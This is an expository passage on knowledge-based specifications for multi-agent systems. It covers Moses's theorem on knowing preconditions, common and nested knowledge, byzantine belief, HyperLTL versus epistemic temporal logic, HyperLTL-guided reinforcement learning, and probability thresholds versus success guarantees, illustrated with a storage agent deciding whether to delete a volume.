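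A specification also needs the knowledge operator to stop an agent from doing something superfluous. The rule "Ask the operator only if you do not know whether the volume is idle" spares the operator unnecessary questions, and no rule about the volume alone has the same effect. The sender in the bit-transmission problem needs such a rule to make it stop. The plain rule "send the bit as long as the receiver lacks it" already makes a deterministic sender continue until it knows that the bit has arrived, but also allows it to keep sending forever.

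A version of the consensus problem in which agents may decide at different times illustrates both kinds of ignorance rule. As before, at most t agents may crash. Moses (2019) starts from a simple protocol in which the agents tell each other everything they know. An agent decides 0 as soon as it knows that some agent started with 0, and decides 1 if it still doesn't know this at time t + 1.

This is safe because at time t + 1 either all the agents still running know of a 0 or none of them does. If one of them knows of a 0 at time m and another does not, at least m agents must have crashed. The rule for deciding 1 does not need a separate justification in terms of knowledge either. If everybody started with 1, an agent that has to decide by time t + 1 must decide 1, so an agent that cannot rule this case out at the deadline must also decide 1.

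Agents often don't need to wait for the deadline, though. An agent may decide 1 only if nobody decides 0. Since agents decide 0 exactly when they know of a 0, it may decide 1 only if no running agent knows of a 0. By the theorem, the agent must then *know* that no running agent knows of a 0. Castañeda, Gonczarowski and Moses (2014) let an agent decide 1 as soon as this condition holds. They proved that the resulting protocol is unbeatable, meaning that no other protocol always decides at least as early and sometimes earlier. Their specification was the ordinary one, which doesn't mention knowledge, and they found the protocol by applying the theorem to it twice.

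### Actions that the local state does not determine

When an action is not conscious, the plain rule can hold without the agent knowing that its condition is met. The smallest example has two runs, and the leaky monitor is silent at the first check in both. In one run the volume is idle and the agent deletes it, and in the other the volume is in use and the agent leaves it alone. Every deletion is safe, but the agent's local state is the same in both runs, so it never knows that the volume is idle.

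It is hard to think of an agent that would produce this system. A deterministic agent would do the same thing in both runs. An agent that tosses a coin after a silent check would not produce it either. The coin's result doesn't depend on the volume, so the agent could also delete a volume in use, and the system has no run in which that happens.

A scheduler could produce the system. In asynchronous systems, agents have no common clock, and something outside them determines when each can move. If the scheduler woke the agent only when the volume was idle, these two runs would be the only ones. But such a scheduler would need access to the volume's status. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues, 2019) excludes this possibility in its model, where the environment wakes agents according to a protocol that may depend on the time but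 not on the state of the system. The storage server that refuses bad requests is a more realistic case. In both cases, a component other than the agent has the information that the agent lacks. A knowledge rule also requires the agent itself to have it.

*Knowledge and Action in DA and BDA* (Moses, 2018) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or do not control when they move. It replaces conscious actions with *state-enabled* ones. Suppose that an agent performs α at some moment and has the same local state at another moment (r′, t′). If α is state-enabled, there is a run that agrees with r′ up to time t′ and in which the agent performs α at that time. The agent could therefore have performed α at (r′, t′), even if it did not.

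Deletion is state-enabled for the agent with the coin but not in the lucky system, where no run combines a silent check, a volume in use and a deletion. The proof needs one extra step. If the agent performs α at (r, t), then for every indistinguishable moment (r′, t′) there is a run r″ with the same history up to t′ in which the agent also performs α at t′. A necessary condition φ holds at (r″, t′), and since r′ and r″ have the same history up to t′, φ also holds at (r′, t′).

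This last step works only if φ depends on the history up to the moment of action. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to delete a volume that somebody will certainly use later if it still exists. "Nobody will use this volume again" is then true whenever the agent deletes the volume, because the deletion makes it true. But the agent does not know it at that moment, since the coin could have landed the other way, and then the volume would have survived and been used. The general version in Moses (2019) therefore needs "minor assumptions" about both the action and the condition.

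Moses pointed out in the original paper that his theorem did not cover asynchronous systems, because in such systems an agent's local state does not determine whether the agent gets to move. The version for state-enabled actions covers them as long as the scheduler could have woken the agent at any of the moments the agent cannot tell apart.

### Knowledge from part of the evidence

A designer may want part of the agent's record to be enough to justify a deletion, perhaps because an auditor will later have only the last line of the log. Suppose a monitor is reliable at the first check, then breaks and stays silent whatever happens. The agent remembers both results and deletes the volume after the second check if the first one was silent. Every deletion is safe, and the agent knows this from its full record. The second silence alone does not show that a deletion is safe, because the broken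 monitor is also silent when the volume is in use.

The theorem does not apply to the auditor's information, because the last line of the log does not determine whether the agent deletes. A rule that requires the last line to establish that the volume is idle is therefore stricter than the plain rule, and the designer has to write it separately. If the agent decides from only part of its record, the theorem applies to that part. For example, if the agent decides from the first result alone and deletes only when the volume is idle, then whenever it deletes, it knows from that result that the volume is idle.

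### Acting together requires common knowledge

Conditions can also concern what other agents do. Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, may fire only simultaneously, and only if a "go" message has reached one of them. The message's arrival is a necessary condition for Bob to fire, so by the theorem he must know about it when he fires. Alice fires only when Bob does, so his knowledge is a necessary condition for her to fire, and she must know that he knows. The argument can be repeated, alternating between the two agents, any number of times.

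A fact φ is *common knowledge* in a group G, written C_G φ, if K_i K_j … K_m φ holds for every finite list i, j, …, m of agents from G, with repetitions allowed. If all agents in a group perform conscious actions that can occur only together, then any necessary condition for one of these actions must be common knowledge in the group when they act. Moses proves this by induction on the length of the list, adding one K at each step as in the example.

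In the firing squad problem, agents must fire together after such a signal. Moses considers the version in which no agent fails. The agents may fire only when the arrival of the "go" message is common knowledge. Common knowledge begins for all members of a group at the same moment, so agents that fire as soon as they have it fire together. No correct protocol that exchanges the same messages lets them fire earlier.

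How long this takes depends on the network. If whoever receives "go" immediately tells everybody else and messages always take one step, the agents can all fire one step later. If messages take one or two steps, an agent that receives the message after one step doesn't know whether the others have it yet. With a shared clock, the recipient of "go" can include the time it arrived in the message, and all the agents can fire two steps after that time. Over a channel that may lose any message, they can never fire, because common knowledge of the signal never arises.

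When some agents may fail, it also matters which agents have to act together. Van der Meyden (2025) notes in *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* that some papers require this of the agents that never fail during the run, and others of the agents that have not failed yet. He clarifies how the choice affects both the specification and the knowledge-based program.

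### Acting in order requires nested knowledge

Charlie's bank account is frozen, and Alice wants to cash a cheque from him. Charlie first has to deposit enough money, then Bob has to reactivate the account, and only then may Alice cash the cheque. The theorem implies that Bob must know about the deposit when he reactivates the account, and that Alice must know about the reactivation when she cashes the cheque. Since Bob reactivates the account only if he knows about the deposit, Alice must know that Bob knows that Charlie has made it.

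If actions 1 to k must happen in that order and ψ is a necessary condition for the first, then when agent j performs action j, it must know that agent j−1 knows, and so on down to agent 1 knowing ψ (K_j K_{j−1} … K_1 ψ). The result assumes that the actions are conscious, that ψ stays true once it is true, and that each agent remembers having acted, for which one bit of memory is enough. The proof adds one K for each agent in the sequence.

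This condition is necessary but not always sufficient. If Bob learns of the deposit on Monday and waits until Wednesday to reactivate the account, Alice may know on Tuesday that he knows, but acting then would still be too early. If each agent acts as soon as its own nested condition holds, they act in the required order, and none could have acted sooner with the same communication.

Chandy and Misra proved in 1986 that nested knowledge requires chains of messages. In an asynchronous system, Alice can come to know that Bob knows about a new event at Charlie only if a chain of messages runs from Charlie through Bob to her. Nataf and Moses (2026) find a similar requirement for shared memory in *Communication Requirements for Linearizable Registers*. A linearizable register is a storage cell, shared by several processes, whose operations have to respect their real-time order. The processes cannot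 observe that order directly, and Nataf and Moses prove that any implementation in an asynchronous system has to create extensive message chains among operations of all types.

Clocks and guaranteed delivery times make some of these messages unnecessary. Suppose that Charlie makes his deposit at time t and immediately tells Bob and Alice, that his messages reach Bob within 10 steps, and that Bob reactivates the account as soon as he hears. If Alice receives her message at t + 2, she can wait until t + 10 and cash the cheque without hearing from Bob. In a variant that Moses (2019) describes, a fourth person, Susan, can reach Bob within 4 steps, and by passing on the news she allows Alice to act at t + 8. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) states the theorem for deterministic protocols in synchronous systems and applies it to related questions about what agents learn from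 silence.

### Agents that may malfunction

The theorem becomes harder to use when an agent's own record may be false. Computer scientists call an agent byzantine if it can deviate from its protocol in any way, for example by lying or remembering things that never happened. In *Communication Modalities*, Kuznets (2024) reports a result that he compares to the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment. For every moment in a system where agents may be byzantine, there is another moment at which the agent has the same local state but everything in its record is fake. So no agent ever knows that a particular event took place, even in a run where every agent works perfectly, and no agent could ever take an action that required such knowledge.

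The remedy is to make the demand only on agents that are working correctly. In place of φ, the necessary condition becomes "if agent i is correct, then φ", and the agent has to know this weaker statement. Kuznets writes it as

B_i φ = K_i (correct_i → φ)

and calls it belief, following earlier work by Moses and Shoham. B_i φ can be false to the facts if agent i is faulty, but a correct agent that acts on it will always find φ true. An agent need not know whether it is correct to follow such a rule. In Kuznets's model the environment carries out all faulty actions, so that what a faulty agent does no longer depends on what it knows.

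Messages also need a weaker interpretation. If Bob reports that the volume is idle, Alice learns only that *if Bob is correct*, he believes it is idle. Kuznets calls this hope. With at most f byzantine agents, Alice can rely on a report only once f + 1 different agents have made it, because at least one of them must then be correct. Kuznets and colleagues prove that an asynchronous agent can attain even hope about an event only through a chain of messages whose senders are all still correct when they send them.

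## Knowledge as a relation between runs: hyperproperties

The operator K refers implicitly to the other runs that look the same to the agent, but a designer can also refer to them explicitly. Knowledge is then one of many relations between runs that a hyperproperty can express. A hyperproperty is a collection of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's traces belongs to the collection.

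### Writing the comparison out

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, a logic for such requirements that extends LTL with quantifiers over traces. A formula is a list of quantifiers, each ∀π ("for every trace π") or ∃π ("for some trace π"), followed by an LTL formula in which every basic fact is labeled with the name of a trace. For example, idle_π means that the volume is idle in π. The temporal operators move along all the named traces in step.

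The translation needs one more operator, the weak until. φ W ψ holds if φ U ψ holds or φ holds forever. The rule G (delete → K idle) then becomes

∀π ∀π′. (delete_π → idle_π′) W (result_π ≠ result_π′)

Here the traces include the monitor's results, and a deletion appears at the same time as the result that prompted it. In words, for any two runs with the same results so far, if the agent deletes the volume in one, the volume is idle in the other. Once the results differ, the pair imposes no further requirement, because the agent remembers all its results and can tell the two runs apart from then on. Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez (2013) use the same pattern for secrecy, requiring two runs to produce the same output until their public inputs differ.

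With the reliable monitor, the policy "delete after a silent first check" has two traces:

- a: idle, silence, deletion;
- b: in use, report, no deletion.

Only a contains a deletion, so only pairs with a as π can break the rule. If π′ is also a, the pair passes because the volume is idle. If π′ is b, the pair also passes because the results differ at the first check.

The leaky monitor adds a third trace, c: in use, silence, deletion. The pair (a, c) fails because the results agree and the volume is in use in c. The pair (c, c) also fails because c contains the deletion of a volume in use. If the storage server refuses such deletions, (c, c) passes but (a, c) still fails.

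Comparing each trace with itself checks the plain rule G (delete → idle), and comparing different traces checks what the knowledge rule requires beyond that. By Moses's theorem, this extra requirement follows from the plain rule if the agent's record determines whether it deletes.

Nested knowledge needs more trace variables. Suppose Alice may delete the volume only if she knows that Bob knows it is idle. The formula has three trace variables, π, π′ and π″, and requires idle_π″ whenever Alice deletes in π, her observations agree in π and π′, and Bob's agree in π′ and π″.

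Older logics also have quantifiers over paths, but these are not enough. CTL*, an extension of LTL, has a quantifier A for "on every path from here". Clarkson and colleagues point out that in a formula of the form AAφ, the second quantifier replaces the first one's path, so φ cannot compare the two.

### Knowing at some moment

The storage rule is easy to translate because it only has to exclude bad pairs of runs. Other statements about knowledge don't have this form. Suppose a maintenance agent sees only a clock, and people use its server at some hours and not at others. The designer requires that at some hour the agent knows the server is unused, written F K (not used). Since all runs look the same to this agent, the server must be unused at the same hour in every possible run.

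The HyperLTL formula ∀π. F (not used_π) requires every run to have an unused hour, but not the same hour in each run. Trace quantifiers come first in HyperLTL, so the hour can depend on the run.

HyperCTL*, which Clarkson and colleagues introduced alongside HyperLTL, allows quantifiers after temporal operators, but a new path has to start from the state that the most recently introduced path has reached. They give the example of a program that first chooses between two branches, and then makes a second choice that does not affect the output. The formula

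∀π. X ∀π′. X (output_π ↔ output_π′)

expresses that after the first choice all continuations give the same output, and no HyperLTL formula is equivalent to it. This quantifier is useful for questions about how the present run might continue. Knowledge also depends on runs that merely look the same to the agent, and these may have separated from the present run at the start.

### Why two results that seem to conflict both hold

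Finkbeiner and colleagues proved in 2013 that every formula of epistemic temporal logic has an equivalent formula in the logic they then called HyperCTL. They first assumed that agents know the time and remember all their observations, then dropped the assumption about time by adding idle steps to the system.

Their proof relies on a detail of the definition. A formula may mention propositions that do not occur in the system, and the path quantifier then ranges over the system's paths with every possible labelling by these extra propositions. A quantifier can therefore choose which moments to mark. For the maintenance agent, one can write

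∃ρ ∀π. F q_ρ ∧ G (q_ρ → not used_π)

where q is an extra proposition. The run ρ matters only for its marks. At least one hour has a mark, and at every marked hour the server is unused in all runs.

The general translation removes one K ψ at a time and uses two such signals. The signal u marks the moments at which the agent must know ψ. The signal t is true up to some moment and false afterwards, and the formula covers every choice of that moment. Every run that matches the actual run's observations while t is true must satisfy ψ at the marked moments in that period. Clarkson and colleagues state corresponding theorems for HyperLTL.

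Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014), in *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics*, restrict the quantifier to the system's own paths with their own labels. They compare this version of HyperCTL* with KCTL*, which is CTL* with K operators for agents that know the time and remember everything they observe. They prove that neither logic can express everything the other can, even for finite-state systems. This does not contradict the 2013 theorem, which uses the wider quantifier. Bozzelli and colleagues explain in a remark that the wider quantifier can simulate quantification over propositions.

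#### What K cannot compare

KCTL* cannot express the requirement that there are two runs x and y such that p holds in x up to and including some moment at which it fails in y, and p has the same truth value in both runs from the next step on. HyperLTL can express this with two quantifiers and one line of temporal logic. With K, one can move from x to a run that looks the same to some agent and evaluate a formula there, but that formula can no longer refer to x. Only the agent's past observations connect the two runs, whereas this requirement compares their futures.

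Bozzelli and colleagues turn this intuition into a proof by constructing two systems for each number n. In every run, p is false for a stretch of blank steps and then holds forever. In the first system, runs x and y both have n blank steps, so they form the required pair. In the second, y has n + 1 blank steps, as another run already did, and no suitable pair remains. Any given KCTL* formula has the same truth value in both systems once n is large enough, because it cannot distinguish n blank steps from n + 1.

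#### What path quantifiers cannot compare

For the other direction, Bozzelli and colleagues use essentially the maintenance agent's requirement that, at some moment after the start, an agent that cannot observe p knows that p is false. This requirement compares all runs at the same moment, however many there are, but a HyperCTL* formula has a fixed number of path variables.

Bozzelli and colleagues again construct two systems for each n, this time with n + 1 runs. In the first system, p is true in at least one run at every moment after the start, so the agent never knows that p is false. The second system differs only at one moment, where p is false in all runs. A HyperCTL* formula of size less than n cannot name every run. In all the runs except the unnamed one, the changed moment looks like nearby moments at which only the unnamed run has p. They arrange the occurrences of p in a nested,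 fractal pattern so that such moments exist whichever run the formula leaves out. Introducing new quantifiers later does not help, because the runs separate at the first step and a later quantifier can only reach the run it starts from.

### Logics that include both

One way to unite the two logics is to add operators for the past and a quantifier that can reach any run. Bozzelli and colleagues write ∀ᴳy for "for every run y from the start, whether or not it passes through the present state", and G⁻ for "at every time up to now". For a run x, K idle becomes

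∀ᴳy. (G⁻ (result_x = result_y) → idle_y)

which is nearly a transcription of the definition of K. The translation from KCTL* takes linear time, and two path variables are always enough. The extended logic is strictly more expressive than both KCTL* and HyperCTL*. It can also express distributed knowledge, which is what a group of agents would know if they pooled their observations. With two storage agents, each with its own monitor, the formula simply requires the results of both monitors to agree in x and y. It is well known that the K operators of the individual agents cannot express this.

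The other way is to quantify over propositions. HyperQPTL adds quantifiers such as ∃q to HyperLTL, so the requirement for the maintenance agent becomes ∃q ∀π. F q ∧ G (q → not used_π), without the auxiliary run ρ. Rabe showed that this logic can encode KLTL, which is LTL with K under the same assumptions about agents. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) prove in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* that KLTL is strictly less expressive than FO[<,E], a first-order logic whose variables stand for moments in runs and whose predicate E holds if two moments occur at the same time. FO[<,E] also includes HyperLTL and is strictly less expressive than HyperQPTL.

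### Common knowledge needs sets of runs

Common knowledge requires quantifying over sets of runs, which none of the quantifiers so far does. Each K in a nested formula such as K₁ K₂ φ leads from one run to the runs that the agent cannot tell apart from it. Common knowledge of φ requires φ to hold in every run that a chain of such steps can reach. The chain can have any finite length, so no fixed list of trace variables is enough.

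Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Hyperproperties*, illustrate this with a system that shows one letter at each step. Agent 1 can see the letters a and d, so it cannot tell b from c. Agent 2 can see c and d, so it cannot tell a from b. In the actual run, a appears n times, followed by d forever. The agents do not have common knowledge that the second letter is a. Agent 2 cannot exclude that the last a was a b, and in a run with that b, agent 1 cannot exclude that it was a c. Repeating this argument for the earlier letters leads to a run that has c from the second position until d appears. The larger n is, the longer this chain of runs becomes.

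Beutner and colleagues add variables for sets of traces. The fact φ is common knowledge on a trace π if there is a set X of traces such that

- π is in X;
- if a trace is in X, so is every trace that some agent cannot tell apart from it;
- φ holds on every trace in X.

Checking such formulas is undecidable in general, so their tool, HySO, approximates the sets from below and above.

The set variables are needed only when the requirement itself mentions common knowledge, such as when an agent must not act until everybody has it. The rule in the firing squad problem is an ordinary trace property, even though agents need common knowledge to follow it.

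### Choosing a notation

With K, the designer describes once, in the model, what each agent observes and remembers. The rule G (delete → K idle) stays the same if the agent gets a second monitor. In HyperLTL, the comparison of observations is part of the formula, so the designer has to change every rule that uses it. Memory also enters the formula. For an agent that knows the time but remembers only its latest result, the storage rule becomes

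∀π ∀π′. G (result_π = result_π′ → (delete_π → idle_π′))

and it is easy to use one version where the other is appropriate. K is also easier to nest, since each K hides a trace variable and a comparison.

But K only compares runs in which the agent's local state is exactly the same. Suppose the designer worries that the log may contain one wrong entry. A sensible rule is that if the agent deletes the volume, the volume must be idle in every run whose results so far differ in at most one place. With the reliable monitor, one silent check is then not enough, because the record "silence" differs only in one place from the record "report". Two silent checks are enough. Let φ stand for delete_π → idle_π′, and let D mean that the results differ now. The rule is

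∀π ∀π′. φ W (φ ∧ D ∧ X (φ W D))

so φ has to hold until the results differ for the second time. Finkbeiner and colleagues count differences in much the same way to express that the code words of an error-correcting code differ in sufficiently many places. To get the same effect with K, the designer could add runs with a wrong log entry to the model. This may be the more honest solution if such errors really happen, but it also changes what every other rule about that agent's knowledge means.

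With either notation, whoever writes the specification must be careful about what counts as an observation. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a program that counts a secret number down to zero. The program satisfies a standard secrecy requirement on its outputs, but someone who can measure how long it runs learns the number.

### Requiring that an agent can explain an outcome

Finkbeiner and Siber combine knowledge with counterfactuals to specify when a system is explainable to an agent. In their example, an applicant and a recruiter repeatedly make simultaneous choices. The applicant applies as an accountant, a salesperson or an IT specialist, and as a man or a woman. The recruiter chooses a preferred job and gender, and the applicant gets an offer if both match. In one version of the system the applicant sees the recruiter's preference afterwards, and in the other it stays hidden.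 The applicant can bring about the same outcomes in both versions, because even when the preference is revealed, the applicant has already chosen.

Their main requirement is that whenever the applicant gets no offer, there are particular attributes that the applicant knows would have led to one. Suppose a woman applies for the IT job when the recruiter wants a woman for sales. If she sees the preference, she knows that applying for sales would have worked. If she does not, there is a run that looks the same to her in which the recruiter wanted an accountant and applying for sales would have failed. She then knows only that *some* other application would have succeeded, which meets a weaker requirement that places the choice of attributes after K instead of before it.

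These counterfactuals, like those of Halpern and Moses, concern the most similar runs in which the condition holds. Finkbeiner and Siber define similarity by a temporal formula that compares three runs, so similarity is a hyperproperty too, and each agent may have its own similarity formula. For example, an applicant who does not regard her gender as something she could have changed may lack an explanation that the recruiter has. Finkbeiner and Siber translate these requirements into FO[<,E], which shows that an algorithm can check them on any finite-state system.

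The same pattern would suit a storage agent that refuses to delete a volume. The designer could require that the user know what would have made the agent delete it.

### Training agents with a HyperLTL formula

In *HYPOLE*, Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use a HyperLTL formula to train a system, whereas the work described so far uses formulas to check finished systems. Their method, HyPOLE, trains several agents by trial and error, each seeing only part of its environment, to maximise the probability that their behaviour satisfies the formula.

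Each trace variable belongs to one agent and ranges over the behaviours that agent's policy produces. In one example, τ₁ is the trace of a firefighting drone and τ₂ that of a medical drone. The formula requires that for every τ₁ there is a τ₂ such that the distance between the drones stays below three until the firefighter reaches a certain cell. With two sampled behaviours for each drone, the samples satisfy this formula with probability 1. If both quantifiers are universal, so that every pair of behaviours must meet the distance condition, the probability is 0.75.

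The method has three steps.

1. It replaces each "there is" by a function that computes the required trace from the universally quantified traces before it. For the medical drone, this function gives a suitable response to each behaviour of the firefighter.
2. It replaces true and false by a number, the robustness value, which measures how well the behaviour so far satisfies the formula. This number serves as the reward at each step.
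3. It trains the agents together, with access to information about all of them, but lets each act alone afterwards. An agent whose behaviour should depend on another's can't observe the other fully by then, so a neural network learns to predict the other's path from the agent's own history.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues tested the method on scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft II and on a wildfire simulation. On one of the hardest StarCraft maps, a corridor, they used a formula that encourages agents to hold a narrow passage and attack from there. QMIX, an existing training algorithm, reached a median win rate of up to about 60% with the reward from this formula, and less than 5% with the benchmark's standard reward. On another map, QMIX with a formula did worse at first and overtook the standard version only after about 700,000 steps. On a third map, the two performed about equally.

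The formulas in these comparisons have only universal quantifiers and describe tactics, such as concentrating fire on one enemy. Some of the gain may therefore come from this tactical advice, and a hand-written reward with the same advice might achieve part of it. The results are also win rates, and nothing guarantees that a trained policy satisfies the formula in every run.

The formulas do not make an agent's permission to act depend on what it knows either. Partial observation limits the information each policy can use, but the trace variables stand for the behaviours of different agents. In the storage rule, by contrast, both variables range over runs of the same agent, and the formula compares what the agent observed in those runs.

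## Requiring a high probability of safety instead of knowledge

With the leaky monitor, the rule "delete only if you know that the volume is idle" never allows a deletion, however many silent checks the agent has seen. The designer can replace K idle with a *threshold requirement*, which permits deletion once the agent's *degree of belief* that the volume is idle reaches a stated value. This degree of belief is the probability that the volume is idle given the agent's local state.

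### Computing the belief and the threshold

The prior probability of 0.8 that the volume is idle means odds of 4 to 1. Silence from the leaky monitor is ten times as likely when the volume is idle as when it is in use, so each silent check multiplies the odds by 10. One silent check raises the probability to 0.976 and two raise it to 0.998, but it never reaches 1, however many checks are silent.

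The threshold can be derived from the benefit b of deleting an idle volume and the loss c from deleting one in use, with leaving the volume alone counted as 0. If p is the agent's degree of belief that the volume is idle, deleting it has the expected value p·b − (1 − p)·c, which is positive exactly when p > c/(b + c). With b = 1 and c = 99, the threshold is 0.99.

| Silent checks | Odds that the volume is idle | Degree of belief | Expected value of deleting |
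|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 0.8 | −19 |
| 1 | 40 to 1 | 0.9756 | −1.44 |
| 2 | 400 to 1 | 0.9975 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4,000 to 1 | 0.9998 | 0.98 |

So two checks are enough. Each tenfold increase in c requires one more, and the agent can reach any threshold below 1 if it waits long enough.

The calculation compares deleting now with never deleting, but the agent could also check again. After two silent checks, waiting for a third result raises the expected value by about 0.22, because the third check would catch nine tenths of the remaining volumes in use. If an hour's delay costs more than that, the agent should delete now. If delay costs nothing, another check is always worth having and the agent never deletes. The threshold c/(b + c) is therefore a minimum, and the cost of delay determines how far beyond it the agent should go. (Some logics of agency build expected utility directly into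 an agent's duties.)

Beliefs above a threshold obey fewer laws than knowledge. They can be false, which is why Wang (2026), in *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic*, describes an operator for "agent i assigns φ a probability of at least θ" as non-factive. An agent's belief can also be above the threshold for each of several claims but below it for all of them together. If the agent deletes 100 unrelated volumes after two silent checks each, it is 99.75% sure that each one was idle, but only about 78% sure that all of them were. A threshold for each volume is enough if the total loss is the sum of the separate losses. If losing several volumes together is worse than that, the designer has to set a threshold for the whole batch.

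Even a probability threshold of 1 can be weaker than knowledge. If a volume stays in use and the leaky monitor keeps checking it forever, the monitor will eventually report the use with probability 1. But the agent doesn't know that this will happen, because the monitor misses every time in some possible run.

### Success on average and belief at each act

A designer who asks for 99% safety may mean either of two things:

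- a *success guarantee*: given that the agent deletes a volume, the probability that the volume is idle is at least 0.99;
- a threshold requirement: whenever the agent deletes a volume, its degree of belief that the volume is idle is at least 0.99.

An agent can meet the success guarantee and still delete some volumes that it knows are in use. If it waits for two silent checks before each deletion, its success rate is 0.9975. If it also deleted volumes that the monitor had just reported in use, and these made up 7 in every 1,000 deletions, its success rate would still be 0.99.

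Zamir and Moses study the difference with an example based on one by Halpern and Tuttle. Alice and Bob should fire together. Alice has a variable "go", which is 1 with probability 0.5, and nobody may fire if it is 0. If Alice fires, the probability that Bob fires with her must be at least 0.95. Each message is lost independently with probability 0.1.

In the agents' protocol, if "go" is 1, Alice sends Bob two messages in the first round and fires at time 2 whatever happens. If Bob receives at least one of them, he replies "Yes" and also fires at time 2. Otherwise he replies "No" and doesn't fire. Both messages get lost with probability 0.01, so the agents fire together with probability 0.99, which is more than the specification requires. The information Alice has when she fires varies from run to run.

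| Bob's reply as Alice sees it | Probability, given that she fires | Her degree of belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| nothing (lost) | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

In the bottom row, Alice fires although she is certain that Bob won't.

The average of her beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.891 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.99 + 0.009 · 0 = 0.99, which is the probability of success. The main theorem of Zamir and Moses is that the two are equal whenever the action α and the fact φ satisfy one condition. The proof has three steps.

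1. Sort the runs in which the agent performs α by its local state when it does so.
2. In each group, the probability that φ holds when the agent acts equals its degree of belief in φ, as long as the act itself carries no further information about φ.
3. Multiply each group's probability by the belief in that group and add up the products. The total is both the probability of success and the average belief.

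The second step needs the condition that Zamir and Moses call local-state independence. At every local state ℓ, φ and the performance of α must be independent events, so that P(φ and α | ℓ) = P(φ | ℓ) · P(α | ℓ). The condition fails, for example, if an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to perform α, and φ is "the agent does not perform α". Whenever the agent performs α, its degree of belief in φ is 1/2, but φ is false. The condition holds if the local state determines whether the agent performs α, or if φ depends only on the history so far, as "the volume is idle" does. It can fail for "nobody will use this volume again" if the agent deletes at random, for the same reason that this fact caused trouble for Moses's theorem.

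The model also assumes finitely many runs, agents that know the time, and an action that occurs at most once in a run. The last restriction is mild, because a designer can treat the first and second deletions as different actions.

Given independence, an agent that meets the threshold whenever it acts therefore also meets the success guarantee. The converse is false, since Zamir and Moses show that an agent can meet the guarantee while its belief almost never reaches the threshold. Suppose that a hidden bit is 1 with probability 0.95, and that the agent always acts and succeeds exactly when the bit is 1. In 1% of all runs, all with bit 1, the agent receives a message that reveals the bit. In the other 99%, its belief that the bit is 1 is 0.94/0.99, or about 0.9495. The agent's success rate is 0.95, but its belief reaches the 0.95 threshold only in the runs with the message.

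In this example, the belief falls only slightly short of the threshold. A high success rate does guarantee strong beliefs most of the time if the threshold is slightly lower. If the success probability is at least 1 − ε², then with probability at least 1 − ε the agent's degree of belief when it acts is at least 1 − ε. To see why, let the agent's doubt be one minus its degree of belief. The average doubt is at most ε². If the doubt exceeded ε in more than a fraction ε of the cases, those cases alone would push the average above ε².

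For Alice's success rate of 0.99, this means a belief of at least 0.9 with probability at least 0.9. A designer who wants a belief of at least 0.99 in at least 99% of deletions can require a success rate of 0.9999. When ε = 0, the agent is always certain when it acts. Certainty here amounts to knowledge because the model has finitely many runs, each with positive probability, so this case is a version of Moses's theorem.

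The equality also shows that removing acts performed with low belief can improve a protocol, because they lower the average. If Alice does not fire after a "No", the probability that both fire, given that she fires, rises from 0.99 to 0.99899.

For some purposes the success guarantee is clearly not enough. Zamir and Moses mention the judge who may convict only if she believes the defendant guilty beyond reasonable doubt. A court that was right in 99% of its convictions would still violate that standard if it occasionally convicted somebody it believed to be innocent. However, an operator can estimate the storage agent's success rate from records of what happened to deleted volumes, while checking the threshold requirement takes a model of which situations the agent could tell apart at each deletion.

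### Choices that are not random

These numbers depend on the prior probability of 0.8. If only one volume in five is idle, the odds start at 1 to 4, and two silent checks raise the agent's probability that the volume is idle to 0.96 instead of 0.998. Sometimes there is no prior, because a user decides whether to use the volume and nobody can say how likely that is.

Zamir and Moses describe the same difficulty for Bob. If "go" is 1 with probability 0.5 and Bob receives no message, the probability that Alice will fire is about 0.01. If something other than chance sets "go", that probability is undefined. The standard remedy, which they trace to Pnueli and to Halpern and Tuttle's *Knowledge, Probability, and Adversaries* (1993), is to fix all the non-random choices. Each way of fixing them is called an adversary and leaves only random choices. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* gives a general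 definition of this approach, which divides the runs into cells according to the initial non-random choice and gives each cell its own probability measure.

If the user's choice is not random, the storage agent faces one cell where the volume is idle and one where it is in use. In the second cell, the probability that the volume is idle is 0, whatever the monitor does. With the leaky monitor, every silent record can occur in that cell. So if the designer requires a belief of 0.99 under every adversary, the agent may delete only when it can rule out the second cell, which is the same as the knowledge rule.

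The designer can still bound the probability that the agent deletes a volume while it is in use. If the agent waits for two silent checks, this probability is at most 0.01 for each volume in use under every adversary, whatever users do. The bound is weaker than a success guarantee, because if all volumes are in use, the agent can destroy one in a hundred, and every deletion it makes is wrong.

The effect is milder if the non-random choice concerns the monitor. Suppose that the volume is idle with probability 0.8 and that only the operator's choice between the two monitors is not random. After one silent check, the agent's belief is 1 in the cell with the reliable monitor and 0.976 in the other. The agent must then wait for a second check if the threshold is 0.99 in both cells.

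How a logic assigns probabilities also determines which requirements it can state. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) uses a knowledge operator for each process but a single probability operator, which gives probabilities from the adversary's point of view. This operator suits guarantees about a protocol, but a threshold requirement needs the probability given an agent's local state. For some logics that combine knowledge and probability, no algorithm can check every specification.

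### Bounding harm when the true model is unknown

An agent often has several hypotheses and some evidence about them, which falls between assuming a known probability and assuming none. Suppose the agent doesn't know how often the monitor misses a volume in use. After watching the monitor on many earlier volumes, and after one silent check on this one, the agent has the following beliefs.

| Hypothesis: share of misses | Probability of the hypothesis | Risk that the volume is in use |
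|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.111 |

The average risk is about 0.003, so a threshold of 0.99 allows the deletion. But if the monitor misses half of the volumes in use, the risk is 0.11.

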